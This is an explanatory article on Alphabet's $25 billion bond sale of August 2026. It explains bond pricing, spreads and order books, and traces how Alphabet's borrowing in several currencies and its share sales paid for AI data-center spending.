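# Alphabet's $25 billion bond sale of August 2026 and how the company pays for AI

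## How a large company sells bonds

On August 6, 2026, Alphabet, the parent company of Google, sold $25 billion of US dollar bonds in ten parts, which it must repay between 2028 and 2066. Investors' orders peaked at about $115 billion, a Bloomberg figure cited in Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs*. The money was for general corporate purposes, which may include repaying older debt, according to *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Alphabet. Apart from its size, the sale followed a routine that large companies have used for decades.

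### Price, coupon and yield

A bond, or note, is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Suppose a company sells a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon (the yearly interest) of 5%. The buyer pays $1,000, receives $50 a year, and gets the $1,000 back at the end of the tenth year. Most US bonds pay the coupon in two halves each year, but assuming one yearly payment keeps the arithmetic simple.

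If market interest rates rise by one percentage point just after the sale, new bonds of the same quality and length will pay $60 a year, so nobody will pay $1,000 for one that pays $50. The old bond will sell for about $926. Its buyer collects $50 a year and gains $74 when the company repays the bond, which together give a return of 6% a year. This is the bond's yield, the yearly return at the price paid for someone who holds the bond until the company repays it, while the coupon is still 5%.

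The price is what the remaining payments are worth today at the market yield. A two-year version of the same bond would be worth 50/1.06 + 1,050/1.06², or about $982, and a forty-year version would be worth about $850. Long bonds lose more because more of their payments lie far off, and investors usually want a higher yield for taking that risk. The *Investor Bulletin* on interest rates from the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the similar example of a 3% bond with nine years left, which falls to $925 when market rates rise from 3% to 4%.

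The company owes $50 a year whatever happens to the bond's price, and an investor who holds the bond until the ten years are up is paid in full unless the company defaults. Higher yields raise the company's interest costs only when it borrows again, which matters a good deal if it plans to borrow often.

Some bonds, called floating-rate notes, instead have a coupon that resets every few months to a benchmark rate plus a fixed margin. Their price therefore hardly changes when market rates move, and the company carries the risk of higher rates.

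### What the spread pays for

Bond investors describe the yield on a company's bond as the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar length plus a spread. If ten-year Treasuries yield 4.5% and the company's ten-year bond yields 5.3%, the spread is 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Alphabet's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2016) for a ten-year note adds a spread of 68 basis points to a Treasury yield of 1.551%, giving a yield of 2.231%. The note's coupon was lower, at 1.998%, so buyers paid about $979 for each $1,000 of face value.

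Part of the spread compensates lenders for the risk of default. If a company has a 1 in 500 chance of defaulting in any year, and a default would cost its lenders 60 cents on the dollar, the expected loss is 12 basis points a year. On a spread of 80 basis points, some of the other 68 compensate lenders for bearing an uncertain loss, and some for the difficulty of reselling the bond. The SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?* explains that the owner of a bond that doesn't trade on an exchange may have to go through a broker, with less price information than the stock market offers, and may not get what the bond is worth.

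The amount of debt a company issues also affects its spread. Many pension funds and insurers hold no more than 2% or 3% of their assets in any one borrower's bonds, Karen Choi of the fund manager Capital Group told Reuters in *US corporate AI debt surge tests investor limits as fatigue emerges*, published by CTV News. An insurer with $50 billion and a 2% limit can lend a company at most $1 billion, however sound it thinks the company is. The company must then find new lenders or attract more money from those still below their limits, and either way it pays more. Neil Sutherland, who runs US bond investing at Schroders, said in the same article that wider spreads at companies such as Amazon and Google are "not really a credit issue" but a matter of how many bonds they issue.

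That may well be right, but the spread alone isn't enough to tell. It could widen from 80 to 100 basis points because investors are more afraid of default or because they have no room for more of the company's bonds. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since a company that issues many bonds has more debt to service.

### What the buyer gets

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to pay on time. The top grade is Aaa at Moody's and AAA at S&P, and the lowest investment grades are Baa and BBB, according to MBS Securities' *Corporate Notes and Bonds*. Bonds rated below investment grade are called high-yield bonds, and they usually pay more because default is more likely.

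Alphabet's August bonds are senior notes. Like the company's earlier notes, they are backed by its general promise to pay. "Senior" means that in a bankruptcy the holders are paid before subordinated lenders and shareholders. If notes are also "unsecured", no particular building or server is collateral for them, and lenders who do have collateral are repaid from it first.

Bond contracts often contain covenants, which are promises such as a ceiling on total debt, but very strong borrowers can often do without them. Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026), for notes in British pounds offered in February, warns buyers that the contract sets no limit on further borrowing and requires no minimum cash flow. It also warns that only the parent company owes the money, while subsidiaries such as Google run most of the business. Anyone who lends directly to a subsidiary has a claim on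 its assets ahead of the parent's bondholders. A buyer may therefore lend for decades with no say over how much more the company borrows, so the initial price of the bonds has to compensate for that risk.

### The day of the sale

A large US company does much of the paperwork for a bond sale long in advance. It files a general prospectus with the SEC, an arrangement known as a shelf registration, and can then sell securities under it at short notice. Alphabet sold its February notes under a prospectus from April 2025. For each sale the company adds a supplement. The preliminary supplement for the February sale left the amounts, interest rates and repayment dates blank because investors had not yet bid.

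The rest usually takes a day. Suppose our company wants $10 billion for ten years, and its existing ten-year bonds trade at 80 basis points over Treasuries. In the morning, the underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, announce initial price talk of 115 basis points. Investors send in orders, and by midday the order book totals $45 billion. The banks then cut the spread to 90, which bankers call tightening. Investors withdraw $15 billion of orders, leaving $30 billion, three times what the company needs. In the afternoon, the company settles the final size. The banks set the yield by adding 90 basis points to the current Treasury yield, then divide the bonds among the bidders.

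The new bond pays 10 basis points more than the company's existing ones. This gap is the new-issue concession, which the Reuters journalist Murugaboopathy (2026) defines as the extra yield a borrower offers, relative to its existing debt, to complete a sale. It costs Alphabet $10 million a year, or $100 million over the life of the bond. The tightening from 115 to 90 basis points saved $25 million a year compared with the opening offer, but the company never expected to pay that much.

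*Firms' Response to Credit Supply* (Hotchkiss, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the times for each step of a bond sale by the racetrack company Churchill Downs. It was a high-yield bond, so the banks quoted a yield instead of a spread. They announced a $300 million offering at 8:07 a.m. and a yield range of 4.75% to 5% at 11:02 a.m. The book closed at 1 p.m. At 3:18 p.m. the company launched the deal at 4.75% and increased it to $500 million.

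Stronger borrowers are less likely to enlarge their bond sales in this way. Hotchkiss and colleagues studied 8,676 US offerings between 1995 and 2018 and found that companies enlarged 34.3% of high-yield offerings but only 11.7% of investment-grade ones. The investment-grade offerings that grew did so by a third on average. Even when orders exceeded 4.5 times the proposed amount, only 16% of issuers borrowed more than they had proposed. Companies seem to decide how much to borrow before the sale and to turn down much of the extra money investors offer.

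Investors pay for the bonds and receive them some days later, at settlement. Alphabet's underwriters planned to settle the sterling notes on the third London business day after pricing, while ordinary trades in the US generally settle in one business day.

### Why the peak order book overstates demand

A fund that wants $100 million of a popular bond, and expects the banks to give it a third of what it asks for, asks for $300 million. When other funds do the same, the banks ration more harshly, and everyone asks for more next time. In Euromoney's *The big bond squeeze*, small investors complain about meagre allocations, while large ones complain that all the other buyers are inflating their orders. The chance of receiving the whole order discourages inflated orders, and GlobalCapital's *The killer app to end order inflation* points out that investors who place them do so at their own risk.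 But bond buyers can limit that risk because they can revise their orders as the price moves and often have a good idea of the total size of the order book.

The banks know all this and have to guess how much each investor really wants, and they can guess wrong. When Uzbekistan sold its first international bonds, orders reached $8.5 billion for a $1 billion deal, with one investor asking for as much as $300 million. Both parts of the deal fell in price the next day, according to GlobalCapital's *I like big books and I cannot lie*.

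Padding inflates the order book, and the wide opening spread inflates it further. A fund may want every bond it orders at a spread of 115 basis points but none at 90, and at midday its order counts in full. Underwriters open with a wide spread to build momentum and make sure the deal sells, and they prefer only to tighten it from there. The International Capital Market Association notes in its handbook for new issues that investors expect guidance to move only in that direction (ICMA, 2018). The book's peak therefore measures demand at a spread that the underwriters are about to tighten.

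*Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) measured the effect in 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds sold from October 2019 to December 2023. The peak book averaged 4.4 times the amount on sale. The banks then tightened the spread from 159 to 134 basis points on average, and the book shrank by 18.6%, or roughly 0.8% for each basis point. The book can shrink much more than this. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July 2026, orders fell from a peak of $62 billion to almost $41 billion after tightening, according to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*. The cover ratio, which is orders divided by the amount on sale, fell from about 2.5 to 1.6. Press reports of this ratio don't always make clear whether they use the peak or the final book.

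A shrinking order book isn't necessarily a bad sign. The drugmaker AstraZeneca lost 44% of its orders on a euro bond sale in August 2026. GlobalCapital's *Don’t fear attrition, watch the spread* treats this and similar cases as hard bargaining, because if many investors walk away at the final price, the company has probably not overpaid. Losing orders could equally mean that the banks started by offering an absurdly high yield.

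A large order book doesn't always mean that investors are confident in the borrower, either. Hotchkiss and colleagues found exceptionally large books during the COVID-19 crisis, when companies were selling their bonds too cheaply. They argue that in a nervous market a few dropped orders can push the price down a long way, so banks offer a higher yield to attract extra orders. Siani (2022) describes a bond from the department store chain Nordstrom that drew $6 billion of orders at a yield of 8.75%. It drew that many because the yield was too high. Short-term investors took 40% of the bond, twice their usual share, and the spread fell by more than 100 basis points within the first day of trading.

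The concession is harder to manipulate than the peak size of the order book or the amount the spread tightens. A bank can inflate both of those by starting with too high a spread, which is why GlobalCapital's *Issuers that prize spread tightening in primary* treats the new-issue premium (another name for the concession) as a better measure of what investors think. The bond's price in the days after the sale is a further check, because by then buyers are trading with money rather than placing bids.

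### Cash, debt or new shares

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, which for a company like Alphabet means mostly servers, data centers and networks. Free cash flow is the cash a company gets from running its business minus its capital expenditure. A company that takes in $100 billion from its operations and spends $110 billion on equipment has a free cash flow of minus $10 billion. It may still report a healthy profit that year, because it pays for a server upfront but its accountants spread the cost over the years the server is used.

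The company can cover the $10 billion from savings, if it has them. This costs only the interest the savings would have earned, but it leaves less for a bad year. It can also sell bonds. At 5%, it then owes $500 million in interest each year and the full $10 billion at the end, however well its business does.

A company that sells new shares does not have to pay dividends or ever buy the shares back, but the buyers own part of the business. If it sells $10 billion of new shares and is worth $1,000 billion afterward, the new shareholders own 1% of it, and their share of a $60 billion yearly profit is $600 million. If profit triples, their share rises to $1.8 billion, while the bondholders still get their $500 million. Managers who expect a large investment to pay off therefore have a reason to borrow for it. If they are wrong, shareholders take the loss first, but the company still owes interest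 on the bonds.

A company pools the money it raises, whatever the source, so an outsider can't trace a particular bond to a particular building. A company that raises $10 billion for general corporate purposes can build a data center, repay an old loan or hold the cash. Hotchkiss and colleagues studied what companies did with the extra money when they enlarged a bond sale. For each additional dollar, investment-grade companies cut their bank debt by 69 cents and added 35 cents to their cash in the quarter of the sale, relative to companies that had not enlarged theirs. The researchers found little evidence that easy credit had led to wasteful investment. But the enlargements averaged $147 million, and the data end in 2018, before technology companies began to borrow tens of billions at a time.

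## How Alphabet became a large borrower, 2016 to June 2026

For most of its history, Google had little need to sell bonds. In 2023 Alphabet took in $101.7 billion from its operations, spent $32.3 billion on capital expenditure, and used most of the rest to buy back shares. It spent $279 billion on buybacks from 2021 to 2025, based on yearly figures from edgar.tools, a website that compiles company filings. Before 2025 the company sold bonds only occasionally, for reasons that had little to do with paying for growth.

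### Borrowing with money in the bank

Google sold $1 billion of ten-year notes in 2014. In August 2016 Alphabet, which had become Google's parent the year before, sold $2 billion more, although it held $78.5 billion of cash. It wanted the money to repay short-term debt, according to a Bloomberg report in Treasury & Risk (2016). Ruth Porat, then chief financial officer, had told investors that the company might "opportunistically" sell bonds to lock in low yields.

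US tax law gave big technology companies another reason to borrow. They kept much of their cash abroad and owed a 35% tax if they brought it home. Bringing back $2 billion could have cost as much as $700 million in tax, while the new notes, at a yield of 2.231%, cost about $45 million a year. Tax can't fully explain Alphabet's borrowing, since about $30 billion of its cash was already in the US.

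In August 2020 Alphabet borrowed $10 billion, again while holding far more in cash and investments, $121 billion according to The Next Web's *Alphabet raises $10B with the biggest, cheapest bond sale in its history* (2020). The Federal Reserve was buying corporate bonds during the pandemic, and yields were extremely low. Investors ordered more than $31 billion of the bonds and accepted a coupon of 0.45%, or $4.5 million a year, on the $1 billion five-year part, as Duguid reported in *Google owner Alphabet issues record $10 billion bond at lowest-ever price* (2020). Alphabet promised $5.75 billion of the money to environmental and social projects, according to Google's *Alphabet issues sustainability bonds to support environmental and social initiatives*.

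At the end of 2024, Alphabet's long-term debt consisted of its 2016 and 2020 bonds, which had a face value of $12 billion. The company's capital expenditure that year averaged about $12 billion every twelve weeks.

### The first large sales, in 2025

At the end of April 2025, Alphabet sold $5 billion of dollar bonds and €6.75 billion of euro bonds, its first in that currency. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $5 Billion and Inaugural €6.75 Billion Offering* (2025) lists May 1 and May 6 as the dates investors were to pay, so some accounts date the sale to May. The coupons averaged 4.89% on the dollar bonds and 3.31% on the euro bonds.

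In November Alphabet sold another $17.5 billion and €6.5 billion of bonds. Investors ordered about $90 billion of the dollar bonds, and the banks cut the spread on the 50-year bonds from about 135 basis points to 107, according to The Star's *Alphabet sells US$25bil bonds* (2025). Martin and Vossos report in *Alphabet taps sterling, Swiss franc markets in mega debt deal* that the company's two euro sales made it the biggest borrower in the euro market in 2025. The November sale was only the fifth time Alphabet had raised capital in the markets since its 2015 reorganization, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $17.5 Billion Offering and €6.5 Billion Offering* (2025).

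This borrowing had not hurt Alphabet's credit ratings. Moody's was expected to rate the November bonds Aa2, the same as the 2016 notes, and S&P was expected to rate them AA+, one notch higher than in 2016.

The table below compares the debt with the spending, in billions of dollars. The figures come from Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 and its *Form 10-Q* for the quarter that ended on June 30, 2026.

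| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Buybacks and dividends | Long-term debt at end (face value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 125.3 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 69.6 | 12.0 |
| 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 55.8 | 49.1 |
| January–June 2026 | 84.9 | 80.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 101.1 |

Alphabet could have paid for its data centers in 2025 without borrowing. Capital expenditure rose by $39 billion, but cash from operations rose by as much, so free cash flow did not change. After buybacks, dividends and payments connected with employees' shares, the company still had about $3 billion left. It borrowed $32 billion more than it repaid that year and added about $28 billion to its cash and securities.

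Alphabet was probably borrowing before it needed the money. In March 2025 it had agreed to pay $32 billion in cash for Wiz, a cloud security company, and it expected to spend far more on data centers in 2026. But it could have freed up the same amount by stopping its buybacks, which cost $45.7 billion in 2025, so it would be equally fair to say it borrowed to keep buying its own shares.

### Six currencies in 2026

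Early in February 2026 Alphabet said its capital expenditure for the year would be up to $185 billion, more than in the previous three years combined. It raised the upper end to $190 billion in April and raised it again in July. On February 9, within a week of the February announcement, it sold $20 billion of dollar bonds. Investors had expected a sale of about $15 billion, and they ordered more than $100 billion, according to The Star's *Alphabet taps global markets in AI arms race*. The banks cut the spread on the 40-year bonds from about 120 basis points to 95.

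The next day Alphabet sold bonds in British pounds and Swiss francs, each the largest corporate sale ever in that currency. These sales brought the total raised to almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). In May the company returned to the euro market and sold its first bonds in Canadian dollars and Japanese yen.

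| Sale in 2026 | Amount | Value on June 30 | Last part due | Average coupon | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $20 billion | $20.0 billion | 2066 | 4.80% | 15 years |
| February | £5.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 2126 | 5.31% | 31 years |
| February | CHF 3.055 billion | $3.8 billion | 2051 | 1.06% | 10 years |
| May | €9 billion | $10.2 billion | 2063 | 3.90% | 13 years |
| May | C$8.5 billion | $6.0 billion | 2056 | 4.35% | 15 years |
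| May | ¥576.5 billion | $3.6 billion | 2066 | 2.65% | 8 years |

The average coupons are not directly comparable because the bonds have different maturities. About 80% of the yen bonds fall due by 2033, based on the amounts in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural ¥576.5 Billion Offering* (2026). A single 100-year bond raises the average maturity of the sterling bonds, which would otherwise be about 15 years.

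### The bond due in 2126

That bond raised £1 billion and pays 6.125% a year. It accounts for about 1% of Alphabet's debt but drew much attention. Investors ordered nearly ten times the amount on sale, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges*, a Reuters story. The planned yield was 1.2 percentage points above that of UK government bonds, according to Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026).

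Most reports called it the first 100-year bond from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997. In 1998, Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial software and equipment, sold $200 million of bonds due in 2098, so the claim depends on whether Rockwell counts as a technology company. City AM's *Will Alphabet’s century bond start a new trend?* argues that it does.

The repayment in 2126 matters very little to the price. At a yield of 6.125%, £1,000 due in a hundred years is worth 1,000/1.06125¹⁰⁰ today, or about £2.60. About 95% of the bond's value comes from the first fifty years of interest, and only 59% from the first fifteen. The average lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 is 15 years, according to an EY figure quoted in GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026). Buyers therefore need Alphabet to last for decades, though not for a century.

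The price risk is also smaller than the bond's length suggests. If yields rise by one percentage point, a 100-year bond with this coupon loses 14% of its price, compared with 12% for a 30-year bond with the same coupon. Piers Ronan of Truist Securities told Reuters that the extra risk over a 30-year bond was not large.

GlobalCapital is more worried. It cites Austria's 100-year bond, which the government sold in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%. By February 2026 the bond yielded 3.68% and its price had fallen to 58.60 per 100 of face value. But the same rise in yields would cut the price of Alphabet's bond by only about 20%, half of what Austria's buyers lost, because its higher coupon gives investors their money back much sooner.

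Life insurers and pension funds buy such long-term bonds because they owe money decades from now and few companies borrow for that long. Analysts at the research firm Covenant Review called the bonds' lack of restrictive covenants a bad precedent, even for a low-risk borrower, because other technology giants offer such covenants.

### What a foreign coupon really costs

Alphabet took on $86 billion of new debt between the start of 2025 and early May 2026, and raised about half of it outside the dollar market. That was a larger share than for any other US hyperscaler (a company that runs computing centers on the largest scale). One reason is that many investors cap how much they lend to any one borrower. A British pension fund that owes its members pounds may still be able to buy Alphabet's bonds when American insurers are close to their caps. Karl Schamotta of the payments company Corpay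 says in The Star's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for AI deal* (2026) that the dollar market is getting crowded, which gives borrowers an incentive to sell elsewhere.

Foreign markets can also absorb only so much Alphabet debt. Investors ordered a little over €18.3 billion of the euro bonds in May, about twice the amount on sale, whereas orders for the dollar bonds in February had peaked at five times the amount on sale. Alphabet paid wider spreads than in November on euro bonds of the same maturity. The new-issue concession rose from 7.8 to 8.8 basis points, a small increase that costs €900,000 a year on €9 billion.

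Most of the apparent saving from the low coupons on Alphabet's Swiss franc bonds is not real. The company pays 1.06% on them and 4.80% on the dollar bonds it sold the day before, a difference of about $140 million a year.

Suppose one franc costs $1.25, and the one-year risk-free interest rate is 0% in francs and 4% in dollars. A company borrows 80 million francs for a year at 1% and exchanges them for $100 million. At the end of the year it owes 80.8 million francs. If the franc still costs $1.25, the company needs $101 million to repay the loan, which has cost it 1%. If the franc has risen to $1.35, the company needs $109 million, and the loan has cost it 9%.

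The company can remove this risk with a forward contract, an agreement to buy francs in a year at a price set today. That price will be close to $1.30. If it were still $1.25, traders could borrow francs at 0%, change them into dollars, earn 4%, and buy the francs back at the agreed price for a risk-free profit. At $1.30 the company needs $105 million to repay the loan with interest, so the hedged loan costs 5%, which is the dollar risk-free rate plus the one percentage point that Swiss lenders charged above the franc risk-free rate.

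After hedging, the cost of the Swiss loan differs from that of a dollar loan only by the difference in spreads and the cost of the hedge. If the company could have borrowed dollars at 4.8%, the Swiss loan was more expensive.

Alphabet doesn't need to hedge all of its foreign debt this way, because it also earns money and owns businesses abroad. If the euro falls, Alphabet's European subsidiaries are worth less in dollars, but it also owes less in dollars on its euro debt. Companies can formally designate debt as a hedge of this kind, and at the end of 2025 Alphabet had done so with nearly all of its euro bonds. By June 30, 2026, its foreign-currency debt had grown much larger, and it had designated $23.8 billion, about half of the total. Derivatives or foreign cash may offset the rest, and some of it may be exposed to exchange rates.

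Even where foreign income covers the interest, a low coupon doesn't by itself make foreign borrowing cheaper. Alphabet could have protected the same Swiss income by borrowing dollars and selling francs forward at $1.30, which would have earned it the same four points. Reaching new buyers and selling less debt in the dollar market are better reasons to issue in six currencies than the low coupons.

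### The June share sale

At the start of June 2026 Alphabet also launched an $80 billion share sale. It increased the sale to $84.75 billion when it set the price, and the total reached $90 billion after the banks used their options to buy extra shares. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) breaks the total into $20.7 billion of common shares for the public, $10 billion of common shares for Berkshire Hathaway, $19.3 billion of preferred shares, and a program to sell up to $40 billion of common shares over time.

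Alphabet sold shares to the public at about $355 for voting Class A shares and $352 for non-voting Class C shares. Berkshire, the investment group that Warren Buffett built, bought equal numbers of each class in a private sale at the same time. Together the two deals added 86 million shares, or about 0.7% of the number outstanding.

Alphabet paid an average of about $189 a share for its 2025 buybacks. It bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, then sold new ones for nearly twice what it had paid in 2025.

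The preferred shares are an unusual cross between a share and a bond. Each has a face value of $1,000, though investors bought them in $50 slices, and pays a dividend of 6.25% a year. Around May 15, 2029 it turns into common shares whether the holder wants it to or not, which is why bankers call it a mandatory convertible. For the series linked to Class A shares, the number of shares the holder gets depends on the average price shortly before that date:

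- At about $355 or less, roughly the price in June 2026, the holder gets 2.816 shares.
- Between about $355 and $444, the holder gets $1,000 worth of shares.
- At $444 or more, the holder gets 2.252 shares.

If the share price is $300 in 2029, the preferred share converts into $845 of stock, about what $1,000 of common shares bought in June would then be worth. At $500, it converts into $1,126 of stock, while the common shares would be worth about $1,408. The holder bears the full loss if the price falls and gives up part of the gain if it rises. In exchange, the holder collects about $184 in dividends by 2029, compared with about $7 on the common shares at the current rate.

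For Alphabet, the arrangement is much closer to selling shares than to borrowing. It never has to pay back the $1,000, and it can pay the dividends, about $1.2 billion a year, in stock. To offset part of the dilution, up to a Class A price of about $533, it also spent $1.0 billion on capped calls, contracts under which banks will give it some of its own shares at conversion if the price has risen far enough.

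The $40 billion program is different because Alphabet may sell the shares but doesn't have to. It had sold none by June 30. The program's main purpose is to raise cash for payments connected with employees' stock awards, not to fund data centers. When employees' shares vest, or become their property, Alphabet holds some back and pays the income tax in cash. Payments connected with these awards totaled $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026.

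After fees, Alphabet received $20.5 billion from the public, $10.0 billion from Berkshire and $19.0 billion from the preferred shares. The total was $49.5 billion, or $48.5 billion after the capped calls, far less than $90 billion. The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* reports that the company raised "nearly $85bn in shares" in June, but that figure includes the whole unsold program.

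Alphabet had listed only general corporate purposes as the use of the bond proceeds, but when it sold common and preferred shares, it also listed capital expenditure on AI infrastructure and computing.

### Where the money went, and what Alphabet owed

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet raised about $51 billion from debt after repayments and nearly as much from selling shares. Its operations brought in slightly more cash than it spent on capital expenditure over the six months, although free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter. It spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mostly Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. It also added about $35 billion to its cash and securities.

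Because Alphabet pools its cash, it matters little that, in a narrow accounting sense, cash from operations paid for the data centers and outside money paid for much of the rest. If capital expenditure had stayed at its early 2025 level, Alphabet would have had $41 billion more for Wiz and everything else, and would have needed far less from investors.

Alphabet's long-term debt at face value rose from $49.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $101.1 billion on June 30, 2026. The bonds it sold in 2026 account for $50.8 billion of the increase. Other long-term debt added $1.7 billion, probably including loans Alphabet took on when it bought Intersect, an energy developer, in March. A stronger dollar reduced the dollar value of the 2025 euro bonds by $0.5 billion.

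About 45% of the total was in foreign currencies, so a 10% fall in the dollar would add roughly $4.6 billion to the debt before any hedges. The only bond Alphabet had to repay within a year was the $2 billion note from 2016, due on August 15, 2026.

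## July 2026: a larger spending plan and a fall in AI bonds

On July 22, 2026, Alphabet reported that its operations had produced $39.1 billion in cash from April to June and that it had spent $44.9 billion on capital expenditure. Free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion (the figures are rounded). According to Fortune (2026), this was the company's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed its shares in 2004. Alphabet also raised its spending forecast for the year, in a month when lenders were already tiring of AI bonds.

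### What lenders saw in the results

The quarter was excellent by most measures. Revenue rose 24% to $119.8 billion, about $3 billion more than analysts had expected (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cloud revenue, which comes from selling computing power and software to other businesses, rose 82%. Net income was $112.2 billion, but most of it came from a rise in the value of Alphabet's stakes in other companies. Alphabet can't use those gains to pay interest until it sells the stakes. Operating income, which excludes these gains, was $40.8 billion.

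Operating income also looks stronger than cash flow because Alphabet charges the cost of its buildings and machines against profit gradually, as depreciation. In the first half of 2026 it paid $80.6 billion for property and equipment but recorded only $13.6 billion of depreciation.

The shortfall was partly due to timing. Alphabet has started selling its own AI chips, called TPUs, for use in customers' data centers, and it pays to build them well before it records the sales. Inventory used $7.7 billion of cash in the first half, though not all of it in the second quarter. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its existing chip contracts in 2027. But the cash figures didn't yet include $29.1 billion of property and equipment that Alphabet had on its books on June 30 and hadn't paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

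The new forecast put capital expenditure for 2026 at $195 billion to $205 billion, up from $180 billion to $190 billion. Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion in the first half, which left $114 billion to $124 billion for the second. If operations again brought in $84.9 billion, as they had in the first half, the company would be about $30 billion to $40 billion short, before dividends and acquisitions. Its operating cash flow has been growing, so the gap could well be smaller. But finance chief Anat Ashkenazi told analysts that free cash flow would remain under pressure and that capital expenditure would rise significantly again in 2027.

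### Why Alphabet raised the forecast

Alphabet (2026) said on its earnings call that the increase came mainly from "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand," so some of the extra $15 billion may be spending it would otherwise have done in 2027. Ashkenazi said that demand still exceeded supply, even after several years of rapid building. Pichai (2026) called the shortage "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption" on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

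There is some evidence for this beyond management's statements. Alphabet planned to rent computing capacity from other companies in the third quarter, at a price that would reduce its cloud profit margin. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said it was worth paying a high price for a few months to keep large customers whose contracts run for years. The cloud business also had a revenue backlog (contracted sales not yet recorded) of $514 billion, up more than $50 billion in three months.

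Some of the demand for computing power comes from Alphabet's own research rather than from paying customers, though. Pichai said that the company first sets aside what it needs to develop its most advanced AI models, then divides the rest among products such as Search, YouTube and cloud services. It could therefore run short even if it had few customers. Lenders have to judge whether the research will be profitable, although they won't share in the profits.

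A JPMorgan analyst asked how Alphabet chooses between debt and shares. Ashkenazi answered that it looks first to cash from operations, then to debt, and had most recently turned to equity. The company had no plan to sell more shares, apart from the program that covers taxes on employees' stock. Bond investors could conclude that Alphabet would have to use savings or new bonds to pay for any spending that operations didn't cover.

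Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% the next day, their worst day in over a year.

### From SpaceX to El Paso

Investors had first shown signs of fatigue in the spring, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, sold $25 billion of bonds on April 30. Orders peaked at $96 billion, compared with about $125 billion for its $30 billion sale the previous October. Nearly every part of the April sale had a wider spread than in October, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026).

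In June SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, sold its first investment-grade bonds, again for $25 billion. It paid 140 basis points over Treasuries on the ten-year part, roughly 40 more than the average for borrowers with similar ratings, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026). Despite that premium, the bonds soon lost value. The 30-year bonds began at a spread of 175 basis points on June 23, and within three days one dealer was quoting them as much as 28 basis points wider. Buyers of the whole issue had paper losses of about $305 million relative to Treasuries, according to a Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Traders suspected that many buyers had wanted a quick profit and sold when it didn't come.

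SpaceX had its own problems, as analysts expected it to burn cash for years and the rating agency Fitch was concerned about its dependence on Elon Musk. In late June, spreads on the long-dated bonds Alphabet sold in February were narrower than at their sale, so investors were still distinguishing between AI borrowers.

Investors' resistance to Amazon's sale on July 7 is harder to attribute to the borrower, because Amazon has a high credit rating and had sold $37 billion of dollar bonds in March without trouble. The new $25 billion sale came as a surprise, and Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest bonds, according to a Bank of America note cited in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026). The 40-year bonds ended at about 125 basis points over Treasuries, and spreads on hyperscalers' existing bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis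 points that day. Bank of America wrote that investors were "pushing back," though it didn't think the resistance was very significant yet.

Technology shares also fell in mid-July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an AI model much cheaper than the leading American ones. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, explains the worry that American AI companies will earn less from what they have built if customers move to cheaper models. By then SpaceX's bonds were trading at yields comparable to those of junk (high-yield) bonds.

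Two days after Alphabet's results, banks began marketing a bond for a Meta data center in El Paso, Texas. Gambale and Barbuscia (2026), in *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center*, write that Alphabet's higher forecast had hurt the market that week, as had a jump in oil prices caused by the war in Iran. The bond's initial price talk was about 287.5 basis points over Treasuries. Banks nearly always narrow the spread after that, but this time they couldn't, and on July 27 the $12.55 billion bond priced at 287.5 basis points, a yield of 7.534%, with orders of only $20 billion.

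The price reflected more than Meta's credit. The borrower is a holding company tied to the investment firm BlackRock, whose funds own 80% of the data center. Meta owns the other 20% and rents the whole site. According to Meta (2026), the first leases last only four years, with options to extend them to 20. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, and certain conditions are met, it must make up any shortfall between the site's market value and a threshold that starts at about $13 billion and declines over time. For example, if the threshold had fallen to $11 billion and the site was worth $7 billion, Meta would pay $4 billion. The bonds are due in 2048, so although the borrower will have repaid part of the debt by the last few years, lenders may then have to rely on the building alone for the rest.

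Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) criticizes lenders more strongly, for financing chips that last three to five years with debt that lasts more than twenty. That criticism doesn't quite fit this deal, because Meta says the project's $14 billion budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The chips may need replacing several times before 2048, but the greater risk for bondholders is that Meta will no longer want the buildings.

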